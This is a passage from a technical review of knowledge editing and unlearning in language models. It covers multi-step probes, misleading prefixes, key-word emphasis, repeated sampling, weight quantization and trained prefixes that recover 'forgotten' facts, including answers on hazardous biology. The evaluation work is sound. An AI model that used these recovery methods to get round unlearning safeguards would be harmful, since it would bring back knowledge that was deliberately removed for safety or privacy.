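Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama3-8B. The edit had a perfect efficacy score of 1.000, but 80 of the 100 chains were still active afterward, which presumably means the model could still complete them at least some of the time.

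| Questions in the chain | IFR | Chains still active after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.200 | 1 of 1 |
| Two | 0.814 | 14 of 20 |
| Three | 0.736 | 23 of 30 |
| Four | 0.484 | 30 of 35 |
| Five | 0.402 | 12 of 14 |

The chain of one question is the direct question. With five replies before the edit and five after, a ratio of 0.200 must mean that Hogwarts appeared in all five replies before the edit and in one after it. So even when asked directly, the edited model still mentioned Hogwarts in one reply out of five. Efficacy does not reflect this because it depends only on which of the two schools is more probable.

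Chains of two questions kept 0.814 of their probability, which puts the probe gap at about 61 percentage points. That gap is large, even considering that the direct-question figure is based on ten replies. The 80 active chains are weaker evidence than 80 separate leaks would be, because some depend on the same last answer, as all those that end with Gryffindor's school do.

Baser and colleagues report an overall IFR of 0.780 for this case, but this does not follow from the values in the table. Weighting each length by its number of chains and by 1/√*n* gives 0.63. Dividing by the weights of the active chains alone gives 0.80, which is closer but still does not match. Even the chains of two and three questions average only 0.77. The appendices work through the formula for a single chain and do not explain the difference. The problem seems confined to this case, because the same calculation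 reproduces the overall scores for AlphaEdit and ROME in the main results. Even at 0.63, most of the indirect evidence would remain.

### Two ways to do badly

The main results cover five editing methods on three models. Alongside IFR, Baser and colleagues report *Preservation*, the average share of its earlier probability that the model still gives to the right answer for facts about other subjects in the graph, such as Gryffindor's link to Hogwarts. A good deep edit would have a low IFR and a high Preservation. AlphaEdit and ROME fail in opposite ways:

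| Model | Method | IFR (lower is better) | Preservation | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 | 0.958 |
| Llama3-8B | ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 0.496 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 0.332 | 0.669 | 0.708 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 0.461 | 0.663 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.196 | 0.500 | 0.792 |

MEMIT's results are similar to AlphaEdit's, as are those of RECT, which limits weight changes to protect the model's general abilities. PRUNE, which limits weight changes over a series of edits, has results similar to ROME's except on Qwen2.5-7B, where its IFR is 0.514. The efficacy scores are all multiples of 1/24, which fits the benchmark's 24 direct questions, so a single edit changes a score by about four percentage points.

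General damage to a model can lower IFR as well as deep editing can, and an edit that reduced the model to gibberish would have a perfect IFR of zero. The column next to ROME's low IFR suggests such damage. If ROME had no special effect on the target fact and simply weakened every link in Llama3-8B's graph to 0.685 of its former strength, a chain of five questions would keep 0.685⁵, or about 0.15. The measured value for such chains is 0.060, so general damage could account for much of the drop, though this crude model doesn't account for all of it.

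Baser and colleagues also point out that AlphaEdit's IFR on Llama3-8B rises from 0.413 for direct questions to 0.641 for chains of three, then falls to 0.351 for chains of five. They attribute the fall to the multiplication, since a longer chain is more likely to include a link that the edit has weakened. Another possible cause is that the mix of facts changes with length. The Harry Potter case, for example, supplies 20 of the 108 two-question chains but only 14 of the 619 five-question ones. The longest chains also matter a good deal for the overall score, because chains of four and five questions together make up 68% of the total despite the weights.

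When GPT-4o reworded the questions for 100 of the chains, ROME still had the lowest IFR on Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and PRUNE on GPT-2 XL. The other rankings were less stable. On Llama3-8B, RECT moved from the third-highest IFR to the highest, at 0.894, so small differences between methods on this test are not very reliable.

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) puts the new fact into the prompt and changes no weights, so the original fact must still be in the weights. The IFR under IKE was high on Llama3-8B (0.756), as one might expect, but on Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.247, lower than for any of the five methods that do change the weights. A low IFR therefore does not prove that an edit has erased the fact.

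### Six ways to ask about a deleted fact

ThinkEval tests each link with a separate question, and the tester combines the answers. In their tests of unlearning, Qian and colleagues instead use a single question that requires the model to work through the whole deduction itself.

They compare six forms of reasoning, built from MQuAKE's facts about the real world and from the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o wrote the questions, with instructions to keep the deleted fact out of the wording. Another model then broke each question back down into single steps, and the researchers rejected it if the steps did not match the original facts. Their score, *forget quality*, is the share of its earlier accuracy that the model has lost:

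forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, forget quality is 75%. A negative score means the model answers more questions correctly than before unlearning. The table gives results, in percent, for four of the six methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to important words in the material it should forget. The alias example comes from the earlier table of implicit probes, and the others follow examples in Qian and colleagues.

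| Form of question | Example | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU | Attention shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which country is Louis Joseph a citizen of? | 72.0 | 71.9 | 22.0 | 5.8 |
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 82.8 | 60.6 | 33.0 | −16.3 |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | What does Harry Potter have to do as a Quidditch Seeker? | 76.7 | 63.0 | 6.8 | −54.8 |
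| Alias (Leibniz's law) | Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George? | 69.1 | 59.9 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 74.7 | 44.3 | 87.9 | 72.5 |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | If the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 33.3 | 31.4 | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Denied consequence (modus tollens) | Every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? | 88.6 | 26.8 | 10.6 | −43.9 |

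The probe gap changes sign between methods. After gradient ascent, the model kept 28% of its accuracy on direct questions and 67% on elimination questions, a gap of 39 points in the expected direction. After RMU, it kept 78% on direct questions and 19% on elimination questions, a gap of 59 points the other way. A tester who assumed that indirect questions always reveal more, and so asked only elimination questions, would have badly overrated RMU.

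The sign of the difference between direct and elimination scores can also change from one model to another under the same method. On Qwen3-14B, RMU's forget quality was 17.7 on direct questions and 14.3 on elimination questions, and on Qwen3-32B it was 50.7 and 29.5. Both models revealed more on the elimination questions, just as indirect questions revealed more when Peleg and colleagues tested RMU on the Challenger facts. Nobody has explained why Llama-3.1-8B shows the opposite pattern.

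Some of these questions are poor tests of memory. The example about Dumbledore's students gives enough information for a model that had never heard of Dumbledore to work out that X is not one of them. If other questions of this form are similar, forget quality should be near zero, and gradient ascent's 88.6 suggests that the model has lost some ability to reason or to answer at all. The negative scores for attention shifting are not necessarily a problem either. Elimination questions have the same weakness to a lesser degree, because once one candidate is ruled out, the next most famous one is easy to guess.

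A model can also fail an indirect question because it has lost reasoning ability. PALU, which flattens the model's predictions at the words that begin an unwanted answer, scored 78.6 on elimination questions and 80.6 on shared properties with Llama-3.1-8B, but it also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. Qian and colleagues quote an overall forget quality of 93.0 for PALU on this model, which is hard to reconcile with their results by question form, none of which is above 80.6. RMU kept 99.2% of the model's earlier reasoning score, so lost reasoning ability does not explain its low accuracy on elimination questions.

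Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers to questions on which unlearning had succeeded. In one test, they sampled five varied replies and counted the answer as recovered if any was correct. In another, they rounded the weights to four-bit precision, and in a third, they repeated key words from the question in the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, sampling recovered 42.4% of the answers to direct questions and 56.3% of those to multi-step ones. Rounding the weights recovered 85.7% and 88.5%.

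Across all models, methods and ways of recovering answers, the recovery rate was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, lower in 12 and equal in 2. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning blocks the surface route to a fact and leaves deeper connections intact. The high recovery rates suggest that much of the knowledge was still there, but the difference between direct and multi-step questions may have a simpler cause. A model that still has all the facts can fail a multi-step question because of a reasoning error, then succeed on another attempt. Sampling five times also gives the model five chances to guess correctly.

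### Stored or rebuilt

A more basic problem with these tests is that a chain can rebuild a fact that the model no longer stores. A perfect local erasure would remove the direct link between Harry and Hogwarts and change nothing else. On the Harry Potter graph, the direct question would then contribute zero, and the other 99 chains would keep their full strength. The formula would give an IFR of 0.98, close to the worst possible score. AlphaEdit's 0.63 is better only because AlphaEdit also weakened other links, including some that perhaps should not have changed.

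IFR cannot distinguish this perfect erasure from an edit that only hides the fact from direct questions, because no question after the first in a chain needs to mention Harry. A high score shows that the pieces from which someone could infer the fact are still there, but it doesn't show whether the model also stores the fact itself.

Breaking the chain on purpose gives better evidence. Suppose an edited model still answers "Hogwarts" when asked "From which school would Harry Potter write to his godfather?" The tester could make a further edit that moves Gryffindor to another school and ask again. If Hogwarts disappears from the reply, the model was probably deriving it by way of Gryffindor. If it remains, the model either stores the answer or has another route to it. This becomes laborious with a hundred known routes, and each new edit may itself damage the model. Invented people, like those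 in the deep unlearning test set, make the work easier because the tester knows every fact and rule from which the model could derive an answer.

In privacy and safety, the ability to derive the fact is itself the harm, so a test that gives a perfect local erasure a bad score is measuring the right thing. This applies to the leaked home address, and also to a model that withholds the final recipe for a weapon but explains every step that leads to it.

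This reply settles what to measure in such cases, but it also shows that a reader can complete the chain by looking up the public facts in it. If the model says that Harry is in Gryffindor, removing "Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts" from its weights does not hide his school, because any reader can look that up. The link to remove is the one specific to the person, in this case Harry's house. Preservation happens to make the same distinction, since it only protects facts whose subject is not Harry.

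However, the objection holds when we judge whether a method erases a fact. An engineer who set out to remove one association, and removed exactly that, has not failed just because it can still be inferred from other facts.

### Which other facts should change

An engineer who accepts deep editing as the goal must still decide what else to edit, and the request seldom specifies this. *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to belief revision, the old philosophical question of what a person should give up when a new belief conflicts with several existing ones. Logic requires that something change but usually allows several ways to restore consistency, so it does not determine which related facts should change too.

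One of KnowGIC's longer chains leads back to the target fact that the Bakersfield sound, a style of country music, comes from the United States. The chain goes from the music to the city of Bakersfield, then to the San Joaquin Valley, Kern County, California and finally the United States. If an editor changes the music's country of origin to Canada, at least one link in the chain must also change to keep the facts consistent. The least destructive choice is to move the music to another city, but then its name makes no sense. Moving Bakersfield to Canada would preserve the sense of the name but make the geography wrong.

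ThinkEval avoids the dilemma by adopting the convention that facts about the edited subject may change and all other facts should stay the same. An editor can therefore get a perfect score on both IFR and Preservation by breaking every chain at its first link. The convention is sensible, but it doesn't specify what should replace the old facts. For example, Ilvermorny has four houses of its own, and the request to move Harry there doesn't determine which one he should join.

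Deleting a fact requires no replacement, but one must still choose which fact to delete. If a route depends on two facts, deleting either one blocks it. If several routes share a fact, deleting it might block them all, but would also remove a fact that many other questions need.

Real updates are often easier than invented ones because the related facts are already settled. When a country gets a new president, for example, the new president's spouse and birthplace are on record. Park and colleagues designed MAKE (Memory-Associated Knowledge Editing) to handle these associated facts. It takes them from the model itself, so the editor doesn't have to list them or look them up in a database.

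MAKE builds on MEMIT, which searches for a change that makes the new object likely, and adds two aims to that search. To bring in the model's information about the new object, Donald Trump, it attaches the words "also known as the" to his name and to the prompt "The president of the U.S. is", then looks for a change that makes the model's predictions after the prompt resemble its predictions after the name. To weaken the connection to the old object, Joe Biden, it finds words among the model's twenty most likely predictions for both Biden and the prompt, leaves out any that also fit Trump, and lowers the probability of the rest.

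Before any edit, Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer that follows from the new object on 24.4% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions. This rose to 34.0% after MEMIT, 35.5% after ROME and 42.0% after MAKE. MAKE's gain was nearly double MEMIT's, but it still failed on more than half of the questions. On the older GPT-2 XL, MAKE gained almost nothing and did slightly worse than ROME (25.7% against 26.4%). Another method, *CaKE* (2025), trains the model to use the new fact in its reasoning, because edits to one or a few layers often fail to reach the layers that later steps rely on. It reports an average improvement of 20% on MQuAKE.

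Most of MAKE's benefit comes from adding new associations. On an extended version of CounterFact, GPT-2 XL edited with MAKE correctly answered 26.2% of questions about the edit's consequences. This fell only to 25.5% without the part of MAKE that weakens the old connection, but to 21.9% without the part that adds knowledge of the new object. These scores count correct new answers, so they do not show how often the model can still produce the old ones.

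MAKE also targets different facts from the ones in ThinkEval's chains. It updates facts that follow from the new object, such as the country that Harry's new school is in. The chains lead back to Hogwarts through other facts about Harry, which MAKE does not set out to change. An edit of this kind could teach the model that Harry's school is in Massachusetts, where Rowling placed Ilvermorny, without changing the model's association between Harry and Gryffindor.

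## Contexts that bring the old answer back

A model can use a chain of questions to rebuild a fact from other facts, so an old answer obtained this way is weak evidence that the edited association is still in the weights. Another group of tests keeps the direct question word for word and changes only the text in front of it, the emphasis on certain words, or the number of times the tester asks. These tests are still explicit probes, and they need no multi-step reasoning, so re-derivation is a less likely explanation for an old answer. But text in front of a question can supply the answer itself, and the strength of much of the evidence depends on whether it did.

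### Superficial editing

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit that replaces a fact *superficial* if the model gives the new object when prompted directly but returns to the original object when certain text precedes the prompt. In their example, the edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returns to Biden if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

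They put three kinds of text, or prefix, before the direct prompt:

- Summary: up to three sentences from the Wikipedia summary of the original object.
- Repetition: the original object several times in a row.
- Question: a yes-or-no question that contains the subject, the relation and the original object, like the one about Biden.

They also use two scores. OM is the share of prompts to which the model answers with the original object. OP is the share for which the original object is more probable than the new one, whatever the model answers. The two scores can differ widely. On one small set of questions, Qwen2.5-14B had an OM of 27% and an OP of 91% after AlphaEdit, so it usually gave a different answer even though the original object was still more probable than the new one for most questions.

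The table gives OM, in percent, for Llama-3-8B on edits from CounterFact. The efficacy figures are for the edits in the summary column. PMET is another locate-and-edit method, and MEND trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

| Method | Efficacy | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49.45 | 30.68 | 29.07 |
| MEND | 98.31 | 35.16 | 34.47 | 33.73 |
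| ROME | 100 | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 94.92 | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |

AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy, yet the summary prefix brought back the original object in 72.53% of cases (which would be 66 of 91 prompts, as the percentages in that column suggest). The question prefix had the weakest effect on this model with every method but the strongest with ROME on two Qwen models, so no kind of prefix is reliably the most effective.

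These figures are failure rates on cases chosen for being hard. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues took facts that the unedited model knew, edited them with ROME, tried the prefixes and kept only the cases in which the original object came back. They did the same with MEMIT and MEND, then pooled the results. At least one of these three methods had therefore failed on every case, and AlphaEdit's failure rate on ordinary edits could be much lower than the 72.53% measured here. The selection did not use AlphaEdit's own failures, however, so its high failure rate relative to ROME and MEMIT still needs an explanation. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces a later editing method, gives AlphaEdit a score of 88.6 out of 100 on prompts that follow a sentence about the original object. The prefixes there are different, but the large gap suggests that selecting hard cases greatly raised the failure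 rate.

### How the prefix changes the answer

To find where the prefix takes effect, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the direct prompt with and without a prefix. They then ran the direct prompt again without the prefix, replacing the residual stream at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the prefixed run. If this changes the answer, that part of the stream carries some of the prefix's effect.

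Two places mattered. The first was the last token of the subject's name, in the early layers, where the replacement made the new object less probable. Xie and colleagues examined this token with the *logit lens*, which converts an internal vector into next-word probabilities as though it came from the final layer. With a prefix, the new object built up more slowly between about layers 5 and 15. The prefix did not revive the original object at this stage, and the original ranked below the new one throughout the early layers.

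The second place was the last token of the prompt, in the later layers, where the replacement made the original object more probable than the new one. The feed-forward blocks there tended to lower the original object's probability, while some attention blocks raised it sharply. When Xie and colleagues set the output of selected attention blocks to zero, the original object no longer became more probable than the new one.

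An attention block contains several *heads*, which work in parallel and each bring in information from earlier tokens differently. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads whose output pointed most clearly to the original object. In Llama-3-8B after ROME, this lowered the original object's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new object's from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads contribute to the old answer's return, but even without them the original object remained more likely than the new one, and most of the probability it lost went to other outputs.

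They then looked inside the heads. Each head multiplies its input *x* by an output matrix, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits that matrix into simple parts. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed directions *uᵢ*:

head output = Σ λᵢ*uᵢ*, where λᵢ = σᵢ(*vᵢ* · *x*)

The matrix determines the directions *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* and the strengths σᵢ, so the prompt only affects how much of each *uᵢ* the head adds to the stream. Xie and colleagues removed the directions one at a time and selected the 5% whose removal most reduced the original object's probability. In one head in layer 27, these directions together put the original object among the five most likely words in 64% of cases, and the new object in under 5%. In a head in layer 23, they put the original object there in only 6% of cases.

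Some of that contrast is built in, because the directions were selected for favouring the original object. Removing them while the model runs is a better test. Removing the top 5% lowered the original object's probability from 61.4% to 52.8%, and removing the top 10% lowered it to 48.6%. The directions therefore have a moderate effect on the answer.

The same analysis gave similar results for unlearning. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B forget a series of targets, and kept questions that the model then refused to answer. For each question, they searched for a string of tokens that made the model give the old answer when added at the end. This left 50 questions about 26 targets. Later attention heads again pointed to the old answer, and removing the top 10% of directions lowered its probability from 54% to 29%. However, the search aimed at a known answer, and it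 might also push a model towards a false one. Running it with false answers would show how much of its success depends on stored knowledge.

### Copying or recall

All three prefixes contain the original object. A prefix about Joe Biden may help the model recall that he was president, or the model may copy his name from the prompt. The attention results don't settle this, because a model would also bring a word from earlier in the prompt to the last token in order to copy it. A direction that makes "Biden" more likely could be used for either recall or copying.

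One way to distinguish copying from a remaining preference for the old answer is to use the same prefixes with an unrelated answer. Suppose an edit changes the answer from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, but repeating "Hogwarts" before the question brings back Hogwarts in 70 of 100 replies. The tester then repeats "Durmstrang" instead. If Durmstrang appears in 40 replies, copying could account for about 40 of the 70, and the other 30 suggest that the model still favours Hogwarts. Another control is to give the same prefixes to a model that never knew the original fact, which is easiest with facts about invented people. OM and OP include neither control, because they only compare the original object with the new one.

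Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, report results that come close to the first control. Their test set, CHED, puts short sentences before the prompts for 21,782 edits from CounterFact. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a sentence may mention either sport or a related word such as FIBA, the international basketball federation. A reply counts as a success only if its first 50 tokens contain the new object and not the original one. The table gives success rates, in percent, for Llama-3-8B. CoRE is the paper's own editing method.

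| Sentence before the prompt | Unedited model | After MEMIT | After CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Mentions the original object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Mentions a word related to the original object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Mentions the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Mentions a word related to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 93.2 |

The first column is a control for copying. The new objects are false, so the unedited model has no such fact to recall, yet mentioning one in a single sentence raised its success rate by nearly 39 points, from 1.3% to 40.1%. After MEMIT, mentioning the original object lowered the success rate by 44.5 points. The two changes don't measure quite the same thing, since a reply can fail without giving the original object, but copying could plausibly explain most of the drop. The prefixes in the superficial-editing tests could encourage even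 more copying, especially those that repeat the answer several times.

The related words are more interesting because they lowered MEMIT's success rate by 18 points without including the answer. Some of this drop may come from the model inferring the answer from a clue, since FIBA strongly suggests basketball, and related words also led the unedited model to give false answers 13.0% of the time. In another test, Park, Choi and colleagues replaced the related words with random ones. When the sentence came from the user in a chat, MEMIT succeeded in 73.9% of cases with words related to the original object and 85.2% with random words. Outside the chat format, the difference was under two points, so the effect of a word's meaning evidently depends on who appears to have said it.

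In an earlier study, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a longer context. They deleted the original object from the subject's Wikipedia profile and put the profile before the prompt. In Llama-2-7B edited with ROME, the share of replies with the new object fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the original object appeared in 26.3%. That share is high given that the unedited model gave the original object in reply to only 31.8% of the direct prompts, or 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples.

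Ma and colleagues conclude that editing suppressed the old memories without erasing them. Their test gives better evidence than one that includes the answer, because the model could not copy the answer. But the model may still be able to infer it from a profile. If someone was born in Lyon and wrote for a Paris newspaper, French is the obvious guess for his native language.

In a separate test, GPT-4 chatted with a model edited with MEMIT, approaching the edited fact through related topics without revealing the new object. In 38% of 50 conversations, the model returned to the original object. In some, it first gave the new object and later denied it.

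### Emphasis on the question's own words

A tester can rule out both copying and new clues by using only words that are already in the question. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, did this with models that had undergone unlearning. They first found each question's key words by removing one token at a time from the prompt:

contribution of a token = log-probability of the answer with the whole prompt − log-probability without that token

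The key words are those whose removal most reduces the answer's probability. When models still answered questions about BBC news stories correctly after unlearning, they relied on much the same key words as before in 69.6% of cases. When they no longer answered correctly, this fell to 35.4%. Unlearning seemed to have weakened the link between these words and the answer, so Zhang and colleagues tried to restore it with a short instruction. For one question, the instruction was "Your answer should focus on How, Northern", which repeated two words from the question.

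Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51.2% of the lost answers about the news, 30.7% of those about the Harry Potter books, and 54.4% of those to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The prompt changed but the weights did not. The model gave its most likely reply each time, so the recovered answers had become the most likely ones again.

These rates probably overestimate how much of the material survives, because Zhang and colleagues tried different combinations of key words for each question. Five key words allow 31 combinations, and each gives the model another chance to produce the correct answer by luck, particularly in a multiple-choice test. Making the same number of attempts on a model that never learned the material would show how many correct answers to expect by chance. The method also takes its key words from the model before unlearning, so someone with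 only the unlearned model would have to guess which words to stress.

### Sampling many answers

An even simpler test is to repeat the same question. Most tests use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, so it gives the same reply every time. In ordinary use, models often choose at random among likely tokens. If an old answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each reply, a greedy test will miss it, but someone who samples 50 replies has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

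*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) measures this risk from repeated samples. In one of its tests, unlearning appeared to have worked under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions. The bound allows for sampling error, so the actual leakage may have been lower. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the average over samples matched the greedy result.

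*Leak@k* (2025) argues that such averages describe a typical reply and don't show how the risk grows as an attacker keeps asking. It also describes how an answer can leak one token at a time. In its example, the model rarely begins its answer with "1", but when it does, it assigns much higher probability to the next parts, "3" and "years". Unlearning that only makes the first token unlikely may therefore leave the rest of the answer intact.

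Key-word emphasis and sampling don't give the model the old answer, so a reply that contains it must come from the weights or from luck. Such a reply is therefore stronger evidence that the fact survived the edit than a reply to a prefix that names the old answer. It still doesn't show whether the model stored the fact or derived it from other facts without writing out the steps. Sampling also gives the model more chances to guess the old answer by luck, so its results need to be compared with the never-learned baseline.

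In tests by Zhang and colleagues, sampling recovered 33.8% of lost answers about the news, 15.3% about Harry Potter and 31.3% about hazardous biology. Emphasis, a small change to the prompt, recovered more on all three topics. This suggests that the change made some lost answers the model's most likely response, so recovering them did not depend on chance.

### One prefix for many facts

A prefix can also be tested on facts that weren't used to design it. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which go into the model in place of ordinary words, to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited questions. They then put it before questions about 1,000 other edited facts. On average over three models and five editing methods, it restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.07% of these other facts, more than a method that undoes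 edits by masking some of the changed weights. A version made of ordinary text, which anyone could type, restored 49.0%.

Because every question used the same prefix, it could not have contained a separate answer for each, so copying is a very unlikely explanation. But the prefix also raised *unedited* models' share of correct answers from 35.8% to 55.1%, so it seems to help models answer factual questions in general as well as counter the edit.

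Baser, Yeo and colleagues also measured how strongly MEMIT's weight change acted with the prefix in place. Its contribution at the edited layers fell by 64 to 87%, because the edit depends on the key that the subject's name produces, and the prefix altered that key. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a prefix weakens the new fact at the subject's name. But the contribution fell about as much for facts that the prefix failed to restore, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring the old answer back.

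### Making edits hold in context

Like ROME, MEMIT averages its key over several lead-ins, and it searches for a value that works with all of them. But these lead-ins begin with common words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact. CoRE, short for Context Robust Editing, builds its lead-ins from the subject, the original object and the new object, which disturb the model more. It also adds a penalty to the search, proportional to

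Σ ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖²

where *hᵢ* and *hⱼ* are the model's internal states after two different lead-ins, and the sum covers every pair of lead-ins at the layers concerned. The penalty favours a value that has the same effect whatever comes before the prompt.

CoRE's gains over MEMIT are largest in the contexts that tend to bring the old answer back. It raised success by 1.5 points without a context, 9 points after a mention of the original object and over 10 points after a related word. *SUIT* reports 92.0 for its own method after a mention of the original object, against 88.6 for AlphaEdit and 73.6 for MEMIT. High success in these contexts can also be a side effect of damage to the model. EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, kept 78.0% success after a mention of the original object, but the model's average score on general tasks fell from 49.9 to 7.4.

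Some edits instead depend too much on context. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models trained on a whole passage recall facts from later in the passage poorly, because they have learned to rely on the text that came before. Putting that text before the question raises the probability of the right answer. Testing an edit only in the context it was trained with would therefore overstate how well it works.

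Perfect robustness would not be desirable. If a user writes "In the original novels, Harry goes to Hogwarts" and then asks about his school in those novels, a model should use what the user has just said. A fairer standard is whether an edited fact withstands misleading text as well as the model's other facts do. After a sentence that mentioned the false object, unedited Llama-3-8B gave that object and left out the true one in 40.1% of cases, so it gave the true answer in at most 59.9%. CoRE's 55.4% looks respectable against that ceiling. But CoRE strengthens the new answer and does nothing specifically to remove the old one, so even an edit that met this standard could leave the original fact in the weights.

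## Where the old fact remains inside the network

When an edited model gives the old answer, the answer alone doesn't show where in the network it came from, so researchers also trace the computation inside the network. Their measurements suggest that the network can retrieve the same fact by different routes for direct and indirect questions, and that many edits change only the route that starts from the subject's name.

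### How a model recalls a fact

Take the prompt "Harry Potter went to school at". In the usual account of factual recall, the model completes it in three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward blocks add information about Harry to the residual stream at the last token of his name. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so this happens without any input from the word "school". The blocks have to add many things about Harry, such as his house and his friends as well as his school.
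2. Information about the relation, "went to school at", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads move the attribute that fits this relation from Harry's name to the last token, where the model predicts "Hogwarts".

The first step is consistent with Meng and colleagues' finding that the middle feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject's name matter most. ROME changes this step.

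Researchers can watch the answer form with the *logit lens*, which Xie and colleagues used on prompts with misleading prefixes. After its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, *W*ᵤ, to give every token in its vocabulary a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same two operations after an earlier layer *l*:

probabilities after layer *l* = softmax(*W*ᵤ*h*ₗ)

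Here *h*ₗ is the stream at one token after layer *l*, and softmax turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If "Hogwarts" has a probability of 1% after layer 12 and 60% after layer 22, the layers in between have moved the stream towards that answer. Wang and colleagues took a similar reading after gradient ascent and saw deleted answers still rising in the middle layers.

### How far one edit reaches

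ROME changes the matrix, *W*, that turns keys into values in one feed-forward block. The edited matrix is

*W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

- *W* and *W′* are the matrix before and after the edit.
- *k*∗ is the key that the subject's name produces.
- *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over the keys *k* from a large sample of ordinary text. It records which directions are common among keys, and multiplying by its inverse, *C*⁻¹, gives the common ones less weight.
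- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.
- Λ is the column (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗), where *v*∗ is the new value. The top is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The bottom is a single number that makes the edit exact.

Multiplying *W′* by *k*∗ gives exactly *v*∗. For any other key *k*, the formula gives

change in value = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*∗ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*∗)

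Every key receives the same change, multiplied by a number that depends on how similar the key is to *k*∗. In the simplest case, *C* is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and all keys have the same length. The number is then the cosine of the angle between the two keys, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the phrase "the Boy Who Lived", another name for Harry, produces a key whose cosine with the key for "Harry Potter" is 0.2, so it receives 20% of the change. If the full change is (5, −10), the change for the alias is (1, −2), and the block returns nearly what it returned before the edit.

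This is the intended result for keys that belong to other subjects. Unfortunately, the matrix treats a different name for Harry the same way as a different person.

The simplification treats *C* as the identity, which it is not in a real model, and this can matter a great deal. Take the keys (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), whose cosine is 0.64. If nearly all keys share the first direction, so that its average squared size is 16 times that of the others, the fraction becomes (0.64/16) / (0.64/16 + 0.36), which is 0.10. So when two keys are similar mainly because all keys are, the edit hardly carries over from one to the other. Keys also differ in length, and a longer one receives more of the change. Finally, the effect on the answer may not be proportional to the change in value. If 20% of the change carries over, it may have no effect after the later layers, or it may be just enough to put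 the new object ahead.

### When the question does not name the subject

An alias still names the subject in the prompt, but a multi-step question may not name it at all. Suppose an edit moves the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, and the tester asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship. The model has to work out "Spain" before it can recall the capital. But the computation for each token passes through the layers only once, in order. If "Spain" emerges only in a middle layer, the model cannot then use the edited block in an earlier one.

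Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, applied the logit lens to the last prompt token to trace two-step questions through the 28-layer model GPT-J. The implicit subject (here, Spain) was strongest in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject, there was no such peak before the answer.

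They then tested whether the model was using the implicit subject. One layer at a time, they changed the stream at the last token so that the subject's tokens got the lowest possible score and other scores changed as little as possible. This made the final answer less probable, especially in layers 17 to 19. Doing the same to an unrelated token had no significant effect.

A similar experiment on the feed-forward blocks pointed to layers 17 to 21, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the answer there. This result is weaker than the first, because they changed a block's output and measured the effect in that same output. It shows that the subject and the answer are linked in what the block adds to the stream. To show that the block retrieves the answer from the subject, they would have had to change its input.

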